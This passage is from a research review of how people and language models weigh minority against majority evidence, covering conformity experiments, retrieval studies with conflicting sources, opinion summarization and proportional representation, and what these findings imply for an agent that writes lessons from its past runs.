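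A field experiment on the Ohio State campus found a similar curve for opinions. Latane and a colleague asked 1,008 people to sign a questionnaire about local newspapers in a "Yes" or a "No" column. Some columns already held strangers' signatures. When a column held one signature, about 20% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with it signed there too, and influence grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures. Neither this experiment nor a study of 154 high-school students, who judged lines against one to seven opponents, showed Asch's threshold at three. The evidence on people therefore favours a smooth curve over a sharp threshold, at least outside Asch's own studies.

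The number of people in a minority also matters, although Moscovici and Faucheux argued that one person can be more influential than several because one person is more likely to stay consistent. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott (1977) put one to four confederates, who called blue slides "blue-green", into groups with six real participants. According to Latane and Wolf, every size of minority had some effect, and three confederates had more effect than one or two. Adding a fourth made no clear difference. It is hard to tell from this study exactly how influence changes with the size of the minority, because participants answered aloud and anyone who yielded added to the minority that the others heard.

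### Repeated voices, rare events and committed groups

Three other findings concern how people count evidence, whether or not there is any conflict between camps.

People are bad at discounting repetition. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) had participants read statements from members of a group and estimate how common an opinion was in it. One member who gave the opinion three times had about 90% of the effect of three members who each gave it once. Statements from one person aren't independent, so three of them should count as little more than one. Participants made this error even when they could see that the statements came from the same person. Weaver and colleagues think this happens because a familiar opinion comes to mind easily and so feels widespread.

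People also link rare things together. In *Illusory Correlation in Interpersonal Perception* (1976), Hamilton and Gifford gave participants 39 statements about members of two groups. Group A had 18 desirable and 8 undesirable acts, and the smaller group B had 9 and 4, the same proportion. Participants later attributed about half of the undesirable acts to group B, which had committed a third of them. When Hamilton and Gifford made desirable acts the rare ones, participants credited group B with too many of those, so a dislike of small groups can't explain the effect.

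Correcting for small samples with a Beta(1,1) prior puts the rate of undesirable acts at 32% for group A and 33% for group B, a difference too small to explain why people judged the smaller group more harshly. Hamilton and Gifford proposed that a rare act by a member of a rare group is doubly noticeable and therefore easier to remember. Later researchers proposed ordinary forgetting instead. As memory fades, the remembered split between desirable and undesirable acts drifts towards even, and it drifts further for 13 acts than for 26. This makes the smaller group look worse even if nothing about it stood out.

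A minority can also take over by being stubborn. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid people in online groups to agree on a name for a face with changing partners. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates joined and always used a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, and the new name took over when they made up about a quarter or more. Participants switched because they earned money by matching their next partner and met the new name more and more often. A reflector isn't rewarded for matching its records, so this threshold has no obvious counterpart in lesson writing, though it may have one in groups of language models that have to coordinate.

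### Three chatbots and one person

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested whether the classic results hold when the other group members are language models. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss two topics in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. One topic was a matter of values, such as whether customers must always tip, and the other was a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Participants marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds.

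All three agents disagreed with 41 of the participants throughout. For another 43, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For the remaining 43, one agent disagreed at first, a second joined it in the third round, and the last in the fourth.

On values, the arrangement made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved. On facts, people moved furthest when all three agents opposed them, and by the last round they had moved 0.75 standard deviations more than people who faced a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee measured movement in either direction, so becoming more committed to one's original view counted as much as moving toward the opposing one. Changing sides is a clearer sign of influence. On the factual topic, 46% of those facing three opponents changed sides at some point, compared with 37% of those who watched the dissent spread and 26% of those facing one dissenter. With groups this small,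 the differences between these percentages could be due to chance.

Lee and Lee suggest that the lone dissenter may have caused a slower, deeper change of the sort Moscovici described, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants' ratings of how far their real beliefs had changed did not differ between the conditions. Nobody asked them again days later, when a delayed effect might have appeared. The experiment also had no condition without a dissenter, so it can't show how many of the 26% would have changed sides anyway.

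The written comments are more informative. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee report that some participants dismissed the agreeing agents as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter because it seemed independent. Others grew suspicious of agents that repeated one another or switched sides without giving a reason. These participants were right to consider whether the agents were separate sources, and a reflector could check this too if each of its records included its source.

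### What might carry over to a reflector

Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists four things that make a minority persuasive: it is consistent, seems confident, seems unbiased, and withstands hostility. Stored records can have the first three, since several logs can contain the same diagnosis in firm language and with exact error messages. But nobody pressures a stored record to change, so its consistency is not a sign of courage. A reflector that treats agreement among records as a sign of conviction would be relying on a cue that is much less informative about logs than about people.

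Two other human tendencies could carry over to language models because they depend on the material rather than on the presence of other people. First, people notice the unusual, and three strange failures among 27 routine successes are likely to stand out to any reader looking for something worth writing down. Second, people treat repetition as support. A language model might do the same for a different reason. A feeling of familiarity may play no part, but text that occurs several times in the model's input can still make similar text more likely in its output.

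Fear of ridicule, the wish to be liked and payment for matching others shouldn't affect a reflector writing to a memory file, because it isn't in front of a group. But language models learn from text by people who had those motives, so they may defer to a majority even when they have no reason to.

The human results suggest seven predictions. The first five assume that the human pattern carries over, and the last two that it doesn't.

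1. Agreement counts for more than number alone. If three records give one diagnosis and the reflector then sees a version in which one of the three contradicts the others, the minority should lose more than a third of its influence.
2. The first few matching records matter most. Going from one to three should change the lesson more than going from eleven to thirteen. Under the square-root rule, three records against 27 would cancel a third of the majority's influence, where an equal count would cancel a ninth.
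3. A minority that varies with the circumstances should have more influence than one that gives the same advice everywhere. It should also produce a narrower lesson, such as "use S on locked files".
4. Copies and retries of one run should count almost as much as separate runs, unless the records show clearly that they have the same origin.
5. A rare outcome in a rare kind of task should get more than its due. The reflector should blame an unusual client or file type for failures that are just as frequent elsewhere.
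6. The minority's lesson should appear openly in the memory. People tend to reveal a minority's influence only indirectly, but a reflector can add a line at no social cost.
7. Nothing special should happen when the minority reaches a quarter of the records. A jump at that point would need some other cause, such as a rule in the agent's software.

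## How language models answer when their sources conflict

Researchers know much more about how language models handle a related task, answering a question from several documents that contradict one another, than about lesson writing itself. Chatbots with web search do this constantly through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and puts them into the model's prompt. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of general-knowledge questions, even when the question is clear.

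In these experiments, models usually don't adopt an answer that only a minority of the documents support. The minority has the most influence when it supports the answer the model would give without any documents, when it states the answer outright or comes last in the prompt, and when the model may give more than one answer. Including a single source twice can also lead a model to adopt that source's answer.

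### Numbers and prior belief

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied how many passages supported each of two conflicting answers. They first asked a model a question without giving it any passages, such as what the capital of the Kingdom of France was, and recorded its answer (Paris) with a supporting passage. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer (Néma). The model read a mixture of passages for both answers, in random order, and picked an answer. The table shows the percentage of times the model picked its original answer on questions about people, places and works.

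| Passages for the model's original answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 33.0% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 64.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 80.8% |

The models usually gave the answer that more passages supported, but their prior beliefs made a large difference. When one passage opposed two others, GPT-4 gave the lone passage's answer about half the time if it matched GPT-4's prior belief, but only 9% of the time if it contradicted that belief. Averaged over the eight models, the figures are 33% and 19%. Their midpoint, 26%, is somewhat below the lone passage's one-third share of the documents.

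*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when they already considered that wrong answer plausible than when they did not, even if both errors are equally common.

The share is the same in the rows for 1 of 2 and 2 of 4, yet the average rises from 54% to 64%. If only the share mattered, the average would not change. However, some of the extra passages came from Wikipedia, so their quality may explain part of the rise.

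Xie and colleagues also tested documents that had nothing to do with the question. They gave the model one passage for each answer and added one, two or three irrelevant ones, so each side's share of the documents fell from a third to a fifth. When ChatGPT chose between the two answers, it still picked the original one 48% of the time. Llama2-7B, a much smaller model, picked it 65% of the time with one irrelevant passage and 68% with three, but it also gave more answers taken from the irrelevant text (13% of the time with three passages, up from 3% with one). Irrelevant documents therefore had little effect on the choice between the two answers. Records that don't bear on a lesson should likewise have little effect on how a reflector weighs the evidence about it.

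A contrary passage also had to be coherent to reliably change the models' answers. When Xie and colleagues changed only a name, so that a passage called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, the models often kept their own answers. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) found that in fact-checking, too, most models gave up a belief more readily when the meaning of the evidence contradicted it than when only a name differed.

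*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a task closer to reading a batch of runs, in which models read records about two groups and chose between them. When the groups were equally large, the models favoured the one with the higher success rate in seven of eight settings, so they could use proportions. But when the smaller group had the higher rate, they still chose the larger group more often in seven of eight settings. A reflector with that habit would prefer direct editing to step S because 24 successes are more than three, regardless of their success rates. This mistake favours the majority over the minority.

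### What makes one document convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) varied the text of the sources while keeping the number on each side equal. They collected real web pages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had them answer the question. A paragraph's win rate is the percentage of such pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

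Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening line that identified the question as the text's topic raised the win rate substantially.

At least with these older models, obvious relevance made a model more likely to give a paragraph's answer, but extra detail and a confident tone did not. This counts against one version of the vividness model. Among an agent's records, a log that ends with "the upload failed because the file was locked" may therefore influence the reflector more than a longer log that shows the failed upload and the lock without connecting them.

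Asking a model which evidence it finds convincing is a poor substitute for such tests. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the models' ratings of a paragraph and its win rate. A reflector's account of how it weighed its records may be no more reliable.

### One account that looks like two

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated three things that usually occur together: how credible a source is, how many sources agree, and how often the text appears. They used 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about fictional people, places and products, so no model could know the right answer. They tested 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

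Schuster and colleagues first showed models two conflicting tables, each attributed to an invented source. All but two of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. The researchers then tested the strongest kind of source, a government agency, against a larger number of social-media accounts.

In one example from Schuster and colleagues, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, while an otherwise identical table from a social-media account gives 15 October 1986. The model has to choose between the two dates. They compared three ways of strengthening the social-media side and measured how much each shifted the models' preference compared with having one table per side. The figures are averages over all models and pairs.

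| Social-media side | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above one shared copy | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

Printing one account's table twice had 89% of the effect of adding a second account with its own copy. In both cases, every model switched to the social-media answer. When the two accounts shared a single table, the models kept the registry's answer.

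To see what the right answer would be, suppose that the registry is right 90% of the time and an account 70%, that separate sources make their mistakes independently, and that one of the two dates is correct. The chances for the registry's date and the account's date are then in these proportions:

```
registry against one account:
    0.9 × 0.3        to  0.1 × 0.7         79% for the registry's date
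registry against two independent accounts:
    0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3  to  0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7   62% for the registry's date
registry against one account printed twice:
    0.9 × 0.3        to  0.1 × 0.7         79% for the registry's date
```

A reader who mistakes the second copy for a second account would put the probability of the registry's date at 62%, when it should have stayed at 79%. With these invented reliabilities, it would take three independent accounts to make the registry's date the less likely one. With other figures, two independent accounts could justify switching sides, but a second copy never could. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the two-source rule used in newsrooms counts independent sources, not publications.

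The models also made the opposite mistake. Two accounts listed above one table had less than a fifth of the effect of two accounts with a table each, although the evidence is equally strong. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared and much less to how many names were listed above it. If reflectors do the same, a memory entry marked "supported by three runs" may have far less influence than the same three runs printed in full.

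The result resembles the experiment in which people gave one person's repeated opinion almost as much weight as several people's opinions. It also fits the prediction that retries of one run will count almost as much as separate runs. Other evidence is less clear. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models discount exact repetitions heavily. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that, on questions without conflicting sources, distinct documents improved answers more than duplicates or paraphrases did for all four models tested.

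Exact copies are also the easy case. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than distinct documents. The paper itself is about medical evidence, where models give too much credit to several reports of the same clinical trial. An agent's retries are more like those reports than like copied tables, because each has its own wording and timing even if they all failed for the same reason.

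Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider who supports each answer and to ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but in most cases the repeated side still won more often than it should have. Training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer the same way with and without a repeated table worked better. Combined with an instruction to assess credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% in one comparison. Such instructions can also weaken the effect of documents that really are distinct. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which statements about sources did this by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is only one to three percentage points when starting from an even chance.

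### Questions with several right answers

The experiments so far make the model choose one answer. A reflector can write down two lessons, so a test that allows several answers is closer to its task. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built such a test, RAMDocs, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. It has 500 questions about ambiguous names, with an average of 2.2 right answers per question. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, for example, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Some of the documents the model receives are irrelevant, and others contain a false answer, such as 1998. The model gets credit for a question only if it gives every right answer and no false one.

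Two of the tests directly varied how many documents supported each answer, each using 200 questions and Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, all the documents were true. One right answer always had a single document, while the other had one, two or three. The score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. So if the model included the single-document answer when the numbers were even, it usually still included it when that document was one of four.

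In the second test, two right answers had one document each, and Wang, Prasad and colleagues added one to three documents that all supported the same false answer. The score fell by 46%. With three added, the false answer had 60% of the documents, so it was no longer in the minority. The score doesn't measure whether the model dropped the right answers, because a response that includes the false answer fails even if it also includes both right ones. For an agent that keeps a list of lessons, a test like this would detect that a bad rule had entered the list, but not whether it had replaced a good one.

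As with the locked files, both answers in the first test are right because they apply to different cases, so a model can keep the minority answer without discounting the majority answer.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues also proposed a method, MADAM-RAG, that makes it harder for numbers alone to decide. It works in four steps.

1. Each document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same model, which answers from that document alone.
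2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. The agents read the joint answer and may defend or revise their own.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer.

Compared with putting all the documents into one prompt, the method raised the score on RAMDocs from 32.6% to 34.4% with Llama 3.3 70B, from 20.6% to 26.4% with Qwen2.5 72B and from 25.0% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. The gains were larger on a set of questions with one right answer and misleading documents, where Qwen2.5 went from 38.5% to 57.7%. The debate also reduced the loss in the test with unequal numbers of true documents. The first step is similar to that of Trace2Skill, which has separate analysts read one run each but then merges their patches without a debate.

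The benefit may come from assessing the documents rather than from making extra calls to the model. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which also used questions from RAMDocs, found that assessing the documents before answering improved accuracy, but that no method with additional calls was reliably better than a single pass. Averaging three judgments instead of using one changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

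A simple vote among documents fails when most of them are wrong. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already settled. For 611 of them, GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages among the top ten results. They got better answers by giving the model background on each source's reliability. Such background could help a model answer correctly when only a minority of sources are reliable, but an agent's records usually all come from the agent itself, so the source's reputation does little to distinguish one record from another.

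### Order, dates and ready-made conclusions

A document's position in the prompt can matter as much as how many other documents agree with it. In one test, Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it. The model kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last. PaLM2 showed the same pattern, with 39% and 72%. ChatGPT slightly favored whichever passage came first, and the order hardly affected GPT-4.

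*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) studied order together with several other cues. Seven open-weight models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had to predict whether a risk would be above or below 0.5 one minute later. In most tests, the prompt contained a series of measurements and a short written summary that pointed to opposite answers. The models did very well when they saw only the source with the right answer, so their errors with both sources came mostly from how they chose between them.

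When nothing else distinguished the sources, the four Qwen3 models tended to follow the numbers, while Llama and Mistral leaned more towards the text. Nearly all the models gave more weight to the source presented last. When the sources covered different periods, most models followed the more recent one quite reliably. They were worse at using signs of poor quality, such as a note that a summary came from partly corrupted data, or a series with half its values missing.

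The largest failures came from a third kind of source, a simulated forecasting tool. The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, then presented the tool's forecast, which contradicted them. In one example, a summary described a risk that was still high and rising at 14:13, and the tool predicted 0.27 for 14:14. When the observations came first and the forecast last, the Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero. Llama and Mistral were much less affected by the forecast. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

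The models gave the tool's ready-made conclusion more weight than the data behind it. Following a forecasting program can be reasonable, because a good one may detect something that a reader misses, but the models had no track record for this one, and its forecast added no new observations. Their preference fits with Wan and colleagues' finding that models favor text that plainly addresses the question. It also suggests that one record in twenty could prevail because it contains an explicit diagnosis, while the others contain only actions and error codes from which the reflector would have to work one out.

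Carletti and colleagues compared one source with one other, so they can't show how many opposing records a ready-made conclusion could outweigh.

### From answering questions to writing lessons

In all of these experiments, the model was given the question, and often the possible answers too. A reflector first has to decide which questions deserve a rule. For example, nobody asks it whether locked files need a copy, and it may not notice that this came up in three runs. It can also add a lesson without dropping another, so the low win rates of minorities in these tests don't imply that a reflector will leave out lessons from a minority of runs.

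Forcing a model to choose an answer can also hide a conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested models that judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. When the evidence conflicted, a single judge picked a side 84% of the time. A majority vote of three judges did so 89% of the time, mostly because all three tended to pick a side. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their tests with one table per side. Eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%, although the tables named no sources and nothing in them could settle the question.

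The results apply more directly to two other steps in an agent's loop. During consolidation, a model may have to choose between "keep totals as formulas" and "enter totals as fixed numbers". If the memory keeps both, the agent may read both before it fills in the next workbook. In each case, the model has a definite question and a few short texts that disagree. It could then choose a lesson because it appears in three wordings or happens to come last.

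An agent's records also contain more material irrelevant to a given lesson than these prompts did. If three runs out of twenty support a lesson, the other seventeen may neither support nor contradict it. Xie and colleagues' test with irrelevant passages suggests that those seventeen would do little to reduce the influence of the three. However, that test used at most five passages, and a reflector may overlook three runs among twenty long logs.

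A reflector's prior beliefs could strongly affect which lessons it records. "Make a copy before editing" is ordinary advice, so a reflector might write it down after a single run. "Enter totals as fixed numbers" contradicts most spreadsheet guides, so a reflector might ignore three runs that support it, even though they justify a rule for that client. None of these experiments tested lessons, but if the pattern holds, a reflector will need more records to learn an unfamiliar lesson than a familiar one.

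Most of the figures come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Schuster et al. and Carletti et al. also measured the probability of each answer directly, without letting the model reason first. But better models still have trouble weighing evidence. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), frontier models passed 85% to 95% of questions when the studies they read were consistent. When the studies conflicted, the stronger models drew conclusions that had support in the evidence but differed from the ones experts would rank first.

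For some of these conflicts, the benchmark's expected answer is one main conclusion, with the important opposing findings kept as limitations. A reflector could write its lessons the same way: "Keep totals as formulas, except for the client whose viewer shows formula cells as blank."

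## Whether summaries of many opinions keep the minority

Governments and companies increasingly use language models to summarize thousands of public comments or product reviews. A summary can include more than one view, so writing a lesson is more like this task than like picking one answer from conflicting documents. Several studies have measured how well such summaries represent each group, and the summaries usually represent minority opinions somewhat less well.

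### A thousand opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models from six companies on Americans' written answers to questions about public issues. To look closely at minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 answers on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country and 1,000 on how AI had changed the respondent's life. Models then summarized all 1,000 answers to a question at once.

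Representativeness here means how well a summary reflects one person's opinion. The researchers had 4,500 people write down their opinion, read a summary and rate it from 1 to 5. They then trained a small language model, the judge, to predict each rating from the person's opinion and the summary. The judge produces a score between 0 and 1, on which one point of the five-point scale equals 0.125. Its scores correlate with people's ratings at about 0.5, which is higher than for general-purpose chatbots but far from perfect.

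The researchers identified minorities in two ways. They counted respondents who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They also used a program to group the answers by stance or topic and pick out the ones least like their neighbours in meaning. The table shows how much lower the minority's average score was.

| Question | Respondents who said they were in a minority | Answers the program found unusual |
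|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | up to 0.08, depending on the model | 0.03 |
| AI in daily life | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

The largest gap is about two-thirds of a rating point, and the others are a third of a point or less. These gaps are larger than chance would produce, since randomly chosen groups of answers differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. When the researchers repeated the second test on ten questions with 300 answers each, the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The gaps may be so similar because all the models neglect unusual opinions to the same degree, or because one judge scored them all. If that judge is worse at recognizing unusual opinions in a summary than common ones, it would produce a similar gap for every model.

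The bigger problem is that the minorities in this study weren't consistent. One unusual answer held that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and another described using AI to ferment kombucha. Each came from about one person. The program compared every answer with its 20 nearest neighbours, so if a hundred people had linked tariffs to race, their answers would have been neighbours and the program probably wouldn't have flagged them as unusual. The respondents who called themselves a minority may not have agreed with one another either. The study is decent evidence that lone opinions fade in a summary, but it provides little evidence about opinions that fifty people share.

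*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines a public consultation on Canada's AI strategy. The government used language models to classify the answers and had staff review the results. Mahajan compared two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, with the 2,496 and 2,757 answers behind them. An answer's coverage is its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence of the summary. Mahajan counts people as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust.

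Those totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average. Who was excluded is more informative. On education, the excluded people included 79% of the 173 who criticized the way schools adopt technology, and none of the 335 who wrote about workforce skills. On trust, they included 88% of the 193 who distrusted both the technology and its oversight. Dissent doesn't fully explain the exclusions, though. Fewer than 1% of 304 sceptics about AI in education were excluded, compared with half of a group that favoured transparency and regulation.

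Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen answers covered the public's answers better than the official summaries did (0.565 against 0.514 on education). Part of that difference may be style, because members of the public write more like each other than like a government report. Coverage was about 0.04 lower for short answers than for comparable longer ones, and about 0.02 higher for assertive answers. The result for assertive answers gives the vividness model a little support. The government combined language models with human review at several stages, so we can't tell how much of these effects the language models caused.

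### A share of the text or a share of the points

Whether a summary has neglected a minority depends on what it should have contained, and researchers who study product reviews disagree about that.

One standard is that a summary should give each opinion the same share it has in the source. If six of eight reviews are positive, about three-quarters of the summary should be too. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) measure this by labelling each sentence of a summary by the opinion it expresses and comparing the shares with those in the source. They applied this measure and three others to small models before and after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights so that it needs less computation. Heavier pruning generally made the summaries less fair, sometimes without lowering their overall quality. *REFER* (2025) uses the same four measures to test prompts that use opinion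 frequencies.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes equal coverage instead. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) explains the idea in its instructions to human raters, which ask them to list the distinct positive and negative points in the reviews, work out what percentage of each a summary mentions, and prefer the summary whose two percentages are closer.

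The standards can conflict. Suppose the six positive reviews make four distinct points between them, and the two negative reviews make another four. A summary with three positive points and one negative point matches the proportions of the reviews, but it contains 75% of the positive points and 25% of the negative ones. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, human raters agreed with the coverage measure on 95% of the groups compared and with a proportional one on 5%. However, the raters had to list every distinct opinion before judging a summary, which probably pushed them towards coverage. *WARP* (2026), which is about answering questions on what a community thinks, includes a test that uses the proportional standard. Under the test's instructions, an answer is misleading if it gives a 10% minority as much weight as a 70% majority.

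For a list of lessons, covering each distinct point seems better than reflecting how often each one came up. The first failure on a locked file adds a new point, while the twenty-fourth successful edit of an ordinary file does not. Frequency still matters for judging how widely a lesson applies, but it needn't determine whether the lesson is included.

Models also differ in how well they preserve disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested them on film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics openly contradicted one another on some aspect, such as plot or pacing. GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised the disagreement reasonably well when they had to weigh the reviews themselves, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Summaries can also weaken opinions that aren't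 in the minority. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change of tone in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. This happened in 6% to 7% of summaries by Llama models and GPT-3.5, and in 21% of those by the small model Phi-3-mini.

A minority can also disappear before summarization starts. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026) save money by giving the model a small subset of the reviews, chosen to match the full set's mix of topics and sentiments. Their simplest method multiplies each topic's share by the size of the subset and rounds to a whole number. In a subset of 20, a topic that makes up 2% of the reviews gets a target of 0.4, which rounds to zero, and the program then rejects every review mainly about that topic. An agent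 that selects runs this way would also miss rare kinds of runs.

### Entitlement to a place on the list

Voting theory defines precisely when a group is large enough to deserve a place. Suppose 30 people comment on a plan for a park and a summary has room for five sentences. Nineteen want more parking, seven want a playground and four want a dog area. Each sentence corresponds to 30/5 = 6 people, so proportional representation gives the parking group three sentences (19/6 is a little over 3) and the playground group one. The dog-area group has fewer than six people, but it has the best claim to the remaining sentence.

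Justified representation is a weaker condition. With n people and k places, any group of at least n/k people who want the same thing must get at least one place that represents them. Five sentences about parking would violate it, because seven people would get nothing. One sentence about parking and one about the playground would satisfy it, whatever the other three contained. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) criticises the condition because, if there are seven places, two very popular opinions may be enough to meet it, which leaves the other five places unconstrained.

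Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, measure influence more finely. They give each place, here a sentence, a price of 1 that its supporters must pay. If all five sentences are about parking, the 19 parking supporters have paid 5 in total, or 0.26 each on average. The seven playground supporters can't have had more than 1/7 (0.14) each, or they could have bought a sentence. So a parking supporter had, on average, at least 1.8 times the influence of a playground supporter.

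In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) applied justified representation to 12 sessions of public deliberations in which participants proposed questions for a panel of experts. Each session had time for only 7 to 11 questions. The researchers assumed that people would be satisfied by questions similar in meaning to their own. For each list of selected questions, they found the largest group that would have preferred the same other question to everything on the list, and divided its size by n/k. A value below 1 satisfies justified representation, and lower values are better. GPT-4o wrote 100 lists per session, reading the proposed questions in a different order each time.

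| How the list was made | Average value over 12 sessions | Sessions with a value below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of participants' questions | 1.25 | 0 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average list | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.44 | 12 |
| Best possible choice of participants' questions | 0.37 | 12 |

In the worst case, a moderator's list left out a group of about 60 people when 27 were enough to deserve a question. GPT-4o's average list did better than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. These results are more favourable to language models than those of the deliberation study, and they concern groups that agree. But they cover only groups near or above the threshold, so a list could leave out smaller groups entirely and still pass.

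The same arithmetic works for an agent's memory if each run counts as a voter for lessons that fit it. With 30 runs, three that agree are entitled to a lesson if there is room for ten, but not if there is room for only five. The analogy fails when the runs are misleading, because they then have no claim to a lesson, while people have a claim to be heard even when they are mistaken. An audit of this kind could therefore detect that a reflector had dropped a group of runs, but not whether it was right to do so.

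### Narrow findings that become general

Summaries can also err by keeping a finding and dropping its limits. For example, a medical abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain treatments or none. A Llama model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

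That example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, who checked 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it left out quantities or the group studied, switched from past to present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in those by human experts.

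Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the instruction. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

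Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse for every model here except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts overall. The most common change was from a quantified statement to a general one, the same kind of change that turns "fixed numbers worked for this client" into "fixed numbers work". Changes from description to advice were much rarer. With the plain request, the four older models in the study made them in only 1.5% to 3% of summaries. A reflector has to make that change every time, because its job is to turn what happened into advice.

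Newer models may have the opposite fault of hedging too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) had models rewrite paragraphs from research papers. In one case GPT-5.5 added only the phrase "across the evaluated configurations", while GPT-6 Astra added two sentences limiting the scope and two about what the results did not show. Elsewhere GPT-6 Astra dropped a figure of 30–50% and replaced a claim that a model was general with a statement that the results didn't establish that it was. Rewriting a paragraph differs from condensing an article, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the 2025 error rates may not apply to current models. A reflector with this habit might write a lesson so hedged that the agent ignores it.

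Summarizing a summary also risks overstating the findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that the one model it tested usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. An agent that consolidates its memory from finished lessons instead of the original runs is working from something like the abstracts.

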